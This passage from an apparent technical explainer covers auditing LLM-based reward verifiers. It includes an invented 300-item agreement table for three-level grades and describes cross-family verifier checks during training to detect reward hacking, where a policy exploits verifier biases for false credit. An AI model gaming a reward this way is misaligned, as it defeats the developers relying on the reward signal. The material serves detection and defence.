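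All six runs contained exploitation, so the results don't show how often the agent raises false alarms. Each run had a single artificial bias that rewarded a recognizable feature. The false credits that Mahmoud and colleagues collected are more varied, and code can't easily count endings that are surprising but not ironic. The agent doesn't repair the reward, so a developer still has to decide what to change.

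### A sequence of checks for three-level grades

Before training, a developer can check the verifier by having people grade a sample of the policy's responses using the same definitions. Rezaei and colleagues chose their verifier with a similar audit, using human yes/no labels on responses to about 500 prompts from each of their two datasets. Every model they tried agreed with people more closely on general requests than on expert questions, so the sample should come from the prompts used in training.

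With three grades, the audit needs a table like this invented one for 300 items.

| Human grade | Verifier: not met | Verifier: partially met | Verifier: fully met | Verifier's average grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not met (100 items) | 60 | 35 | 5 | 0.23 |
| Partially met (80 items) | 10 | 50 | 20 | 0.56 |
| Fully met (120 items) | 2 | 28 | 90 | 0.87 |

The verifier's grades separate unmet, partially met and fully met items less than they should, even though its overall average of 0.57 is close to the human average of 0.53. The expected grade rises by 0.34 instead of 0.5 when an item goes from unmet to partially met, and by 0.30 when it goes from partially to fully met.

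The middle grade, "Partially Met", is worth checking separately. In this example, the verifier gives it 113 times but matches the human grade in only 50 of those cases. In 35 cases, it gives half credit to a response that deserves none. A developer can check which items produce these cases, whether the verifier gives the same grade a second time, and whether it uses the middle grade for requirements such as banned words, where partial credit makes no sense. Those items could be graded yes/no or checked by a program instead. These steps are inferred from how yes/no verifiers fail, and no study described here has tested them in training.

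During training, a verifier from another model family can grade held-out responses at regular intervals. Yang and colleagues tested this every 20 steps and Mahmoud and colleagues every 25, both with yes/no grades. It is a warning sign if this verifier's scores fall while the training reward rises. A constant difference between the two matters less, because one verifier may be stricter.

In a run the size of ACE-RL's, grading 300 responses every 20 steps would add less than 1% to the number of verifier calls. If the second verifier cost 20 times as much per call, as Claude Sonnet did relative to GPT-4o-mini, the total cost of grading would rise by about 15%. With three grades, it would make sense to track new half credits separately from new full credits, but this is also untested.

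A second verifier using the same checklist can't detect items missing from it, so the trained policy also needs a test that wasn't used in the reward. Researchers have used programs that run exact checks, comparisons without a checklist, and human raters for such tests, including for ACE-RL. Since model judges sometimes give opposite verdicts without a checklist, people should compare at least a sample of the responses. They should see the original request and both complete answers, but not the checklist, and say which they would rather have received.
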